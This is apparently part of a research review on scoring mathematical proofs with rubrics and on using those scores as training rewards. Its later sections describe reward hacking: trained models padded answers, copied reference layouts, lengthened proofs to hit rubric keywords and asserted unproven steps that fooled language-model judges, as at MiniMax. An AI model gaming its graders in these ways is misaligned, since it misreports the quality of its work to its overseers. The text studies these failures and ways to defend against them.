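*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding scores as the default way to combine criteria, and treats the choice of weights as separate from the choice of formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a drawback of adding, which is that an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones.

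Taking the minimum, $S_{\min}=\min_i s_i$, rules this out, because the worst score becomes the total. A veto instead keeps the sum but cancels it if a named criterion fails:

$$S_{\text{veto}}=S_{\text{sum}}\prod_{i\in V}v_i$$

Here $V$ is the set of criteria with a veto, and $v_i$ is 1 if the proof passes criterion $i$ and 0 if it fails. *CARE* (2026) uses a formula like this. For the false proof about √2 + √3, the minimum and the total with a veto on accuracy are both 0.

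The table adds the circular proof from earlier, in which every statement is true, and a sound but badly written proof. A criterion with a veto fails if its score is below 5.

| | False rule | Circular | Sound but untidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Valid inference | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Clarity | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Formatting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
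| **Minimum** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Veto on accuracy** | 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| **Veto on accuracy and inference** | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |

The mean puts the circular proof above the sound one. The minimum ranks the sound proof highest but gives it only 2 points, because its formatting is poor. A veto on accuracy alone accepts the circular proof. Only the veto on both accuracy and inference rejects the two invalid proofs and accepts the sound one.

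A veto can also allow for minor flaws. The rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the total to zero if any essential criterion gets less than half marks, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial marks. If accuracy and inference are the essential criteria, a proof that gets 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for inference keeps its sum, but one that gets 8 for both scores zero.

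### Can better weights fix the sum?

If accuracy has the weight $a$ and inference the weight $b$, the false proof about √2 + √3 scores

$$10(1-a-b)+2b=10-10a-8b$$

Raising both weights from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the proof's total from 6.4 to 4.6, so it now fails. But the circular proof still passes with 7 points, because it loses marks only for inference.

If a proof scores 0 on one essential criterion and 10 on the rest, a weighted sum with a pass mark of 6 rejects it only when that criterion has a weight above 0.4. At most two criteria can have such a weight. Alternatively, the pass mark could be raised. With five equal weights and a pass mark above 8, a single zero fails a proof, but the sound but untidy proof would also fail, because it has 7 points.

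Combining the scores differently doesn't help if a criterion itself averages out the error. If a judge scores inference by the share of valid steps, a proof with one invalid step out of 30 gets about 9.7 out of 10 for inference. The minimum of all the scores is then also about 9.7 if the others are no lower, and a veto on inference scores below 5 doesn't reject the proof. The judge has to decide, yes or no, whether every necessary step is valid.

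### What it costs to require every step to pass

If a proof passes only when every step passes, a single mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound proof. Suppose a judge passes each sound step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A sound 10-step proof then passes with probability $0.98^{10}\approx0.82$, and a sound 30-step proof with probability $0.98^{30}\approx0.55$.

This fits the NVIDIA-led study in which a judge that required every step to pass accepted only 36 percent of valid proofs. If each proof had 30 steps, a pass rate of about 97 percent per step would be enough to produce that result.

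Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use a model to decide which objections to a proof should count. First, the same model, in a separate call, rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A judge then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites from other modules are correct. Finally, a "calibrator" reads all the objections and gives a verdict, following instructions about how strict to be. It can dismiss an objection about a typo and still count one about a false lemma.

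They tested the method on Hard2Verify, the collection of competition solutions with a label for every step. After eight runs, it had found around 90 percent of the faulty steps, about as many as an ordinary judge, but it wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps per proof. Without the calibrator, the balance between real and false objections was worse.

### Rejecting a proof if any reading finds a fault

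Repeated readings raise the same problem. Suppose one reading catches the fault in a flawed proof with probability 0.6 and wrongly rejects a sound one with probability 0.05. The table shows what would happen with three independent readings.

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Majority of three | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Reject if any of three finds a fault | 0.94 | 0.14 |

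The bottom row comes from $1-0.4^3$ and $1-0.95^3$. The majority vote catches few extra faults, which may help explain why Huang and colleagues saw almost no benefit from it. A majority vote is less likely than a single reading to catch a fault that each reading catches less than half the time.

Whether 0.94 is good enough depends on how many of the proofs are flawed. If 50 of 100 are flawed, the strict rule accepts about 3 flawed proofs and 43 sound ones. If 90 of 100 are flawed, which is plausible for very hard problems, it accepts about 6 flawed proofs and 9 sound ones. About 40 percent of the accepted proofs are then flawed.

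These figures also assume that mistakes are independent across readings. Suppose instead that half of the faults are easy, with a 0.9 chance of being caught in each reading, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance. One reading still catches 60 percent of faults on average, but three readings catch only 83 percent. If the mistakes are the same in every reading, three readings are no better or worse than one. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce both the benefit and the drawback of the strict rule.

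Barkallah and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation is strong for research mathematics. They used 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of the First Proof challenge. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. An ordinary judge, GPT-5.5, found 54 percent of them in one run. If its runs had been independent, two would have found about 79 percent, but extra runs hardly helped. The modular method found 66 percent in one run and 71 percent with more runs. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, a smaller model missed about 40 percent of the errors after eight runs with either method.

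Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with those of weaker judges that made similar mistakes.

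### Credit that depends on earlier steps

Sums also don't account for how later steps of a proof rely on earlier ones, so a flawed solution to the cupcake problem could get full credit for steps that depended on a broken definition. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called GEAR that reduces the credit for a criterion when something it depends on fails.

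GEAR starts from a graph of the dependencies between criteria, drawn up before anyone grades an answer. The judge gives each criterion a score $p_i$ from 0 to 1. GEAR then works through the graph and replaces each score with

$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of criterion $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when prerequisite $j$ certainly fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the other one holds. The total is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

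Suppose the judge gives the conclusion about √2 + √3 a 1 but gives a 0 to the claim about sums, on which the conclusion strongly depends. The conclusion's score then drops to 0.2. If the judge were less certain and gave the claim 0.4, the conclusion's score would be $0.4+0.6\times0.2=0.52$. A hard gate, which gives no credit unless the prerequisite scores at least 0.5, would reduce the conclusion's score to 0 in both cases.

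Lv and colleagues used each rule to train two small models, then tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The average score was 66.5 with a plain weighted sum, about 64 with hard gates and 73.3 with GEAR. They suggest hard gates did worse than the plain sum because the judge's verdicts were unreliable, so one wrong verdict could remove credit the answer deserved. GEAR lost its advantage over the plain sum on the medical tasks when the links were randomly rearranged.

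The researchers got about half of the improvement from a much simpler change. They wrote each dependency into the criterion itself and added up the scores as usual, and the average was 70.2. A marking scheme could do the same by giving points for Hall's theorem "only if the solution applies it to a correctly defined graph".

None of these tasks was a proof, and in a long proof the formula can leave steps far from an error with most of their credit, even though they rely on it. In a chain of ten steps, each strongly dependent on the one before, the first step might be false while the judge gives every later step a 1 because it follows from its predecessor. The second step would then keep 0.2 of its credit, the third $0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.36$, and the tenth 0.87, although the tenth is no better supported than the second. Linking the false step directly to everything that relies on it would largely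 prevent this, but somebody would have to include all those links. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as a step that either of two lemmas would justify.

### Partial credit and a separate verdict

*PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dependency rule designed for proofs. It tested AI systems on 51 published results in applied mathematics. For each result, a hidden marking scheme divides 100 points among at least six checkpoints, each containing three claims. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, grades every claim from 0 to 4, where 4 means a complete and correct derivation.

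The claims form a dependency graph. If $g_i$ is the grade for claim $i$, the grade that counts is

$$\tilde g_i=\min\bigl(g_i,\ h(\tilde g_j)\text{ for every prerequisite }j\bigr)$$

where $h$ is 4 for a prerequisite with full marks, 3 for a prerequisite graded 3, and 2 for anything lower. A perfect derivation from a false lemma therefore gets half marks. The cap stays at half marks however far the claim is from the error, so credit doesn't recover along a chain as it can with GEAR. Half marks are still generous for work that supports nothing.

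The grader also takes off 3, 10 or 30 points for a minor, major or fatal gap that the claims don't cover. It can't deduct points for a gap that has already lowered a grade, which avoids the double counting that Ma and colleagues found in ProofGrader.

A proof can therefore earn every point in the scheme, have a fatal gap elsewhere and still score 70. For this reason, the grader also decides separately whether the proof establishes the theorem. The grader answers yes only if the proof reaches the original conclusion, uses only permitted assumptions and justifies every inference it needs. The proof doesn't have to include the intermediate claims in the marking scheme, so one that takes another route can count as complete even if it loses points.

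The table compares the six systems. All of them used the same model to write their proofs.

| System | Average partial-credit score (0–100) | Complete proofs out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 59.25 | 11 |
| Prompt with a self-check | 60.87 | 14 |
| QED | 62.22 | 9 |
| Rethlas | 67.33 | 16 |
| Iteris | 68.05 | 17 |
| PACE | 75.16 | 20 |

QED earned more partial credit than either simple prompt but completed fewer proofs. Someone who wants finished proofs would choose the wrong system if they looked only at the average score.

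The separate verdict may have made little difference to individual proofs, though. For each of the six systems, the number of complete proofs equals the number of proofs with 100 points, so requiring full marks would have given the same totals. Perhaps few valid proofs departed far enough from the marking schemes to lose points, or the grader rarely recognised those that did. The grades and the verdict come from a single review by one model, so a mistake in that review can affect both, although experts who re-examined some of the submissions confirmed their scores.

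### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A veto works poorly for ranking attempts at a hard problem because, like a pass/fail verdict, it doesn't distinguish between the flawed ones. A better ranking puts the proofs that establish the theorem first and orders the rest by partial credit, with a limit on the credit for steps that depend on an error. Clarity can break ties without ranking a false proof above a sound one.

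A judge certifying a proof should require every essential criterion to pass, without giving partial credit or letting good marks elsewhere compensate for a failure. The judge also has little need to adjust credit for dependencies between steps. If each step is checked on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct, one invalid step is enough to reject the proof, whatever the verdicts on later steps. Dependencies matter only when the invalid step belongs to a lemma that the conclusion never uses. Reading the proof several times and rejecting it if any reading finds a fault suits certification, provided the judge makes few unfounded objections or somebody reviews the rejections.

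An author repairing a proof needs the individual verdicts more than any total. Dependencies also help, because the author can trace them from a doubtful conclusion back to the step that needs fixing. Checking each module as if the others were correct keeps one false lemma from causing an objection to everything built on it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could use fault reports to revise its proofs on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 parallel checks of the whole text, and 22 when the checks moved from the whole proof to smaller parts. This last method used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering directly. With only six problems, the size of the gain is uncertain. On another set of competition problems, some revisions turned correct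 solutions into wrong ones.

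## What changes when rubric scores are used in training?

A fault report can help a model revise one proof, but a grade used as a training reward affects every proof the model writes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts that scored well. A popular algorithm called GRPO compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

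$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative one. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the two have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

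When a problem has a final answer, the simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the problem asks whether √2 + √3 is rational. The argument that two irrational numbers always have an irrational sum reaches the right answer, so it gets the same reward as a valid proof. Training then makes the model more likely to use the false rule again, including on problems where it leads to a wrong answer.

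### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by rewarding only correct final answers, to examine what it would learn. They collected 680 of its solutions to 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed categories for the unsound solutions that reached a right answer, then four PhD students checked the solutions and refined the categories into six.

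| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and concluding that $n^2+n$ is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value of $x$ after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
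| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding $x=-5$ instead of $x=5$ when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

These flaws vary in severity. A missing check that $x$ isn't zero may take one line to repair, but a *miracle step* omits the main argument. For example, one problem asked for every pair of functions satisfying an equation. After two failed guesses, the model produced the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it, then checked only the case $n=1$.

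Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers before this training. They made it give only a final answer and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of the problems with other flaws. In one of the competitions, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 percent of the time. The results fit with memorisation but don't prove it, since the model could also have used clues in the problem to narrow down the answer.

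Leading models of 2025 also sometimes reached right answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers chose 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. Human annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers to these problems, and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. Some of o4-mini's failures may reflect its habit of leaving out steps.

### The rubric reward model

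To reward the reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. They instructed it to write criteria about specific actions, such as "correctly writes the distance formula", and to avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and separate criteria for particular methods. In the prompt's example, the task is to prove that four points form a square. Showing that all four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because a rhombus that isn't a square also has four equal sides.

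Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10. In a manual check of 1,320 scores, the researchers judged 12 too high and 7 too low. They then trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the scores. This *rubric reward model* reads a problem, its rubric and a solution, then writes an analysis. Although the rubric contains several criteria, the reward is a single overall score, an integer from 0 to 10.

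The rubric reward model detected unsound solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-4B prompted with a list of the six kinds of flaw. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the rubric, because the researchers trained the rubric reward model for the task but only prompted Qwen3-4B. Of the solutions to which the rubric reward model gave full marks, 17.6 percent were unsound.

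### What the rubric reward improved

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with this reward and compared the resulting model with the version trained on answers alone. The table shows the results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition. The first column gives the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had the right answer. Its figures were calculated from the gaps the researchers report. The second column, *verified pass@1024*, gives the share for which at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning.

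| Training reward | Right answer at least once (percent) | Right answer with sound reasoning at least once (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Rubric score | 83.9 | 62.6 |

The verified figures correspond to 8 problems with answer-only reward and about 19 with the rubric reward. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the reasoning was sound, and it had also written the rubrics and assigned the training scores. A model trained on those scores might have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rated highly without reasoning any better. To check for this, human annotators independently judged 859 of the solutions.

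| Training reward | Sound solutions that Gemini rejected | Unsound solutions that Gemini accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41 of 251 | 8 of 152 |
| Rubric score | 52 of 304 | 1 of 153 |

Gemini rejected about one sound solution in six from each model, so these mistakes don't favour the rubric-trained model, but the rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations". Accepting an unsound solution matters more than rejecting a sound one, because one such mistake in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. Gemini accepted unsound solutions more often from the answer-trained model, so if anything its errors probably made the improvement look smaller.

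Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they leave out any undetected miracle steps in those solutions.

One problem shows both changes. A point undergoes the same transformation six times, and the task is to find where it started. The answer-trained model's solution reversed only two of the transformations but treated the result as if all six had been reversed. The answer was still correct because applying this transformation twice returns the point to where it was. The rubric-trained model proved that fact and used it correctly, then made a minor error in an unnecessary check at the end.

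### Rewarding individual steps

The rubric reward model gives a solution one score, which applies to its good and bad steps alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step. It judged 18.2 percent of the steps to be wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9 percent to be right in solutions with a wrong answer. Rewarding only the answer encourages the wrong steps in the first group and discourages the right steps in the second.

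Some caution is needed with the 49.9 percent figure because the judge's prompt told it to assume that the earlier steps were correct. A step that follows from a mistake can therefore count as right, even though it supports nothing. The judge also found no wrong step in 18 solutions with wrong answers, so it probably missed some errors.

Xie and colleagues assign the reward to steps as follows:

1. GPT-5 writes several solutions to each training problem. It then compares those with right and wrong answers and writes a rubric of up to eight items. These cover expected steps, pitfalls, optional insights and the final answer.
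2. During training, the model numbers the steps of its solution. GPT-OSS-20B decides whether each rubric item applies and which step it belongs to.
3. The expected steps share a total of 0.8 points, the optional insights share 1 point and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point. Each step gets the sum for its items.
4. The method compares that sum with the sums for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem.

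If step $k$ of attempt $i$ has the sum $d_{i,k}$, the advantage of every token in that step is

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{answer}}+\frac{d_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $A_i^{\text{answer}}$ is mainly the usual advantage for a right answer, with a small contribution for correct formatting, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums for step $k$.

Suppose two well-formatted attempts both conclude that √2 + √3 is irrational, so their answer advantages are 0. In step 2, one attempt squares the sum correctly and earns 0.27 points, while the other uses the false rule about sums and loses 1 point. After normalisation, the tokens in these two steps have advantages of 1 and −1. Training therefore encourages the correct step and discourages the incorrect one, without changing the reward for the rest of either attempt.

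The normalisation sometimes compares steps that aren't equivalent, because the second step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the second step of another. But without it, average accuracy fell to 56.76 percent, and the model began putting all its reasoning into one long step, which then received all the credit.

The table compares the average share of right final answers on six mathematics benchmarks.

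| Training reward | Qwen3-8B (percent) | Qwen3-32B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Answer only, using an improved version of GRPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric verdicts pooled into one reward | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric verdicts assigned to steps | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Both kinds of rubric training used the same criteria and judge, so comparing the last two rows is a good test of assigning verdicts to steps instead of pooling them. Assigning verdicts to steps scored 3.57 points higher than pooling for the smaller model and 2.75 points higher for the larger one. Pooling gained only 1.70 and 0.75 points over answer-only reward. For the larger model, most of the gain from assigning verdicts to steps came from two benchmarks, on which the researchers ran only one attempt per problem.

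There are also signs of better reasoning, though the evidence is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a right answer and no wrong steps when verdicts were assigned to steps, compared with 10 of 29 when the verdicts were pooled. The sample is too small to show much, and a language model judged the steps. In a larger sample of 960 solutions per model, assigning verdicts to steps reduced looping, where the model keeps revising its work without making progress, from 48.1 to 26.5 percent.

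### Combining the grade with the answer

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler grade. GPT-OSS-20B reads the problem, a reference solution and an attempt, then gives 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for largely correct reasoning with minor issues, and 1 for fully correct reasoning. They call this a rubric, but it is one overall judgment on much the same scale that the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier uses.

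When trained with a reward based only on the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.3 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, then fell to 43.0 percent. By then, 69 percent of its attempts had an advantage of 0, up from about 40 percent, because it more often got every attempt at a problem right.

Rewarding only the reasoning grade worked much worse. Accuracy reached 44.0 percent in the first 300 training steps, but then the solutions grew longer without improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the average grade approached its maximum. Tan and colleagues suggest that the judge gave some long, wrong solutions good grades and that training then made such solutions more common.

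Mang and colleagues also trained with a rubric score alone and saw no such collapse, but their run lasted only 200 steps. The model that collapsed was still improving at step 200. The runs used different models, graders and amounts of data per step, so the step numbers aren't directly comparable, but the shorter run may have ended before a collapse could appear.

Adding the reasoning grade to the answer reward would only reduce the danger. With equal weights, a wrong answer whose reasoning gets a 1 would tie with a right answer whose reasoning gets a 0. Multiplying the two rewards ensures that a wrong answer always earns 0. Training with this product was stable, but accuracy peaked at 46.7 percent, barely higher than with the answer reward alone.

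PAPO instead calculates two advantages and adds them:

$$A_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}+\frac{g_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $g_i$ is the grade for the reasoning. The second term applies only to attempts with right answers, so a good grade can't help an attempt with a wrong answer. Only attempts with right answers count towards $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$.

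Suppose four of eight attempts have the right answer, two with a grade of 1 and two with a grade of 0.5.

| Attempt | Advantage when the rewards are multiplied | Advantage with PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, grade 1 | 1.51 | 2 |
| Right answer, grade 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.90 | −1 |

Multiplication still encourages the solutions with flawed reasoning, while PAPO neither encourages nor discourages them in this case. Tan and colleagues emphasise that PAPO can keep learning from problems where every answer is right, but multiplying the rewards gives the same advantages on those problems. The difference between the two methods must therefore come from problems with both right and wrong answers.

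PAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's best score on OlympiadBench to 51.3 percent. Across five models and six benchmarks, it beat answer-only reward in 28 of 30 comparisons. Training with random grades instead did worse than answer-only reward, which suggests the model was learning from the content of the grades. In a sample from an easier benchmark, human annotators agreed with the judge on 94.6 percent of the solutions with right answers.

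A version with five levels reached 54.7 percent. That version also used a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, so the result doesn't show whether five levels are better than three.

Keeping the answer and rubric rewards separate made less difference in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Merging the two before assigning the reward to steps lowered average accuracy by only 0.47 points.

### Training a small model to write proofs

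All three studies trained models on problems with final answers, but for proofs the grade has to supply the whole reward. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write Olympiad-level proofs in ordinary prose. Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 problems, in the style used with ProofGrader. GPT-OSS-20B used these schemes to give each proof a single grade from 0 to 7.

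Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The researchers kept incorrect proofs in this set because they thought the model could still learn about proof writing from them. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. It also practised working in rounds, continuing each time from a summary of its progress.

The table shows average grades on two proof benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and the share of correct answers on a third benchmark.

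| Model | IMO-ProofBench (percent) | ProofBench (percent) | IMO-AnswerBench (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion parameters) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

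The marking schemes explain only part of these strong results for such a small model. On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement before combining attempts came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2, which had learned from whole-proof verdicts. Reinforcement learning added only half a point. Combining attempts added another 17 points but used about 22 times as many tokens.

Reinforcement learning helped much more on ProofBench, adding 11.6 points. ProofBench's marking schemes are in the same style as the training schemes, so the model may partly have learned what such schemes reward. But accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench also rose 10 points, even though training didn't include answer-only questions. A preference for a particular style of proof can't easily explain that gain.

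An experienced evaluator on the team checked Gemini's grades on a sample of proofs and agreed with them on most problems. The evaluator also noticed that the starting model often produced circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, and blamed these flaws on its earlier training for final answers.

### Which alternative did the rubric beat?

Beating answer-only reward is different from beating an overall judgment of the reasoning, and most of these studies tested only the former.

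| Study | Judgment used in the reward | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | One score guided by a rubric | Answer-only reward |
| Xie and colleagues | Separate verdicts assigned to steps, plus the answer | Answer-only reward, and the same verdicts pooled |
| Tan and colleagues | One overall grade, plus the answer | Answer-only reward |
| Qu and colleagues | One grade guided by a marking scheme | The same model at earlier stages, and other models |

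There is good evidence that judging the reasoning works better than rewarding only the answer. This doesn't require separate criteria, because PAPO's single three-level grade was enough to produce the improvement. The step-wise experiment shows that separate verdicts are more useful when each one affects only the step it judges. But the experiment didn't include a judge that gave the reasoning one overall grade, so it can't show that separate verdicts were better than a single grade.

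The closest available comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, used medical answers rather than proofs. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion did slightly worse than a single rating guided by the same criteria.

Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubric from the ability of Gemini, which supplied the training scores. They considered a test without rubrics too expensive, estimating that Gemini would need about 200 calls per problem to score every step of ten solutions. But an overall score needs only one call per solution, and they already made their training scores that way. Gemini could score the same solutions without the rubric, and the researchers could train a second reward model on those scores. They could also test separate criteria by training a third reward model to predict the marks for each rubric item, then combining those marks by a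 fixed rule. Human experts would then grade proofs from models trained with each of the three rewards.

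## Which kind of score is easier to exploit in training?

Human experts would have to grade those proofs because a model's reward can rise during training without its proofs improving. A grader that is accurate on ordinary proofs can still be a poor source of reward, since training changes which proofs the grader receives.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times. One proof is valid, ten have a flaw that the grader always misses, and the grader correctly rejects the other 989. The grader therefore judges 99 percent of the proofs correctly. Training then makes every accepted kind of proof more likely by the same factor, until the model writes almost nothing else. There are still ten flawed proofs for every valid one, so about 91 percent of the model's proofs are now flawed, and the grader accepts them all.

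On an easier problem with 200 valid proofs and the same ten misleading ones, fewer than 5 percent of the proofs would be flawed. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model rarely solves.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a toy version of this. The right answer is a string of six pairs of digits, each digit a 1 or a 2, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a right answer, but it gives the same reward to a wrong answer whose last pair is correct. A random guess passes one time in four and is completely right one time in 4,096.

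Some grading errors do more harm than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. A computer can work out exactly which facts such a decision depended on. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. The models learned to pad their explanations, and one cited eight facts when only three mattered. The flawed grader's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87 on average.

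Another flawed grader gave credit for citing the facts that mattered and deducted nothing for extra ones, much like a rubric that only lists what to include. Its score ended at 0.97, while the true score ended at 0.69. Random errors in the reward mainly weakened the learning signal, and a language-model judge did no harm in this setting. The damaging errors favoured something the model could easily do more of.

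*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it includes no dedicated test for reward hacking. On legal and financial tasks, average answer length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900 with every verifier tested, and the results don't show how much of the extra text was useful.

### What went wrong with MiniMax's M2

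*MaxProof*, a post by the Chinese AI company MiniMax about training its M3 model to write proofs, describes an earlier attempt with the M2 model. A single language-model judge with a rubric provided the reward. The training metrics kept improving, but MiniMax concluded that the model wasn't really getting better at mathematics.

The company measured the problem by comparing the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer rose from about 2.9 to 8.0 percent. The false-positive rate must have been higher, because it is calculated over flawed proofs only rather than all proofs.

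The proofs also nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. MiniMax explains that a long text is more likely to contain the rubric's keywords and to convince the judge that the argument is sufficient. The model began to copy the layout of reference solutions, and 70 to 80 percent of its proofs had the same kinds of headings. At difficult points, it asserted results that it should have derived. People could easily spot these gaps, but the judge sometimes gave these proofs high scores. The model also drifted towards the kind of writing to which this particular judge gave higher scores.

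M2's judge had a rubric and still rewarded style. Its failures don't show what would have happened with only an overall score.

These changes were gradual, and tests on a fixed set of proofs did not fully reveal them. MiniMax now monitors nine signals during training, including length, layout similarity and the gap between training and test scores.

### The layered verifier for M3

For M3, MiniMax built a verifier with four layers:

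1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long solutions.
2. A model rewrites the remaining proofs in a common format.
3. Three verifiers score each proof in parallel. They differ in the model they use and in whether they have a marking scheme.
4. The lowest score becomes the reward.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes similar rewriting, which MathArena used to compare models more fairly. In training, rewriting also removes the incentive to change the layout, since the judge never sees the original, but it doesn't supply the reasoning missing from an unsupported assertion.

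The verifiers without a marking scheme have to find errors on their own. MiniMax included them to stop the model from learning to satisfy patterns in the rubric. Because the lowest score counts, a proof that has every expected step but relies on a false claim gets a low score unless it misleads all three verifiers.

Taking the minimum also lowers the scores of some valid proofs. MiniMax accepts this because it considers avoiding false positives more important than average accuracy. The company doesn't train with GRPO, but the advantages GRPO would assign to attempts show why this choice can make sense. If all eight attempts at a problem are flawed and the grader accepts one, that attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, and training strongly encourages it. If two attempts are valid and the grader wrongly rejects one of them, the rejected attempt has an advantage of $-1/\sqrt7\approx-0.38$,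 so training discourages it only slightly, while the other valid attempt still gets 2.65. If the grader rejects the only valid attempt, all the advantages are 0 and the problem has no effect on training.

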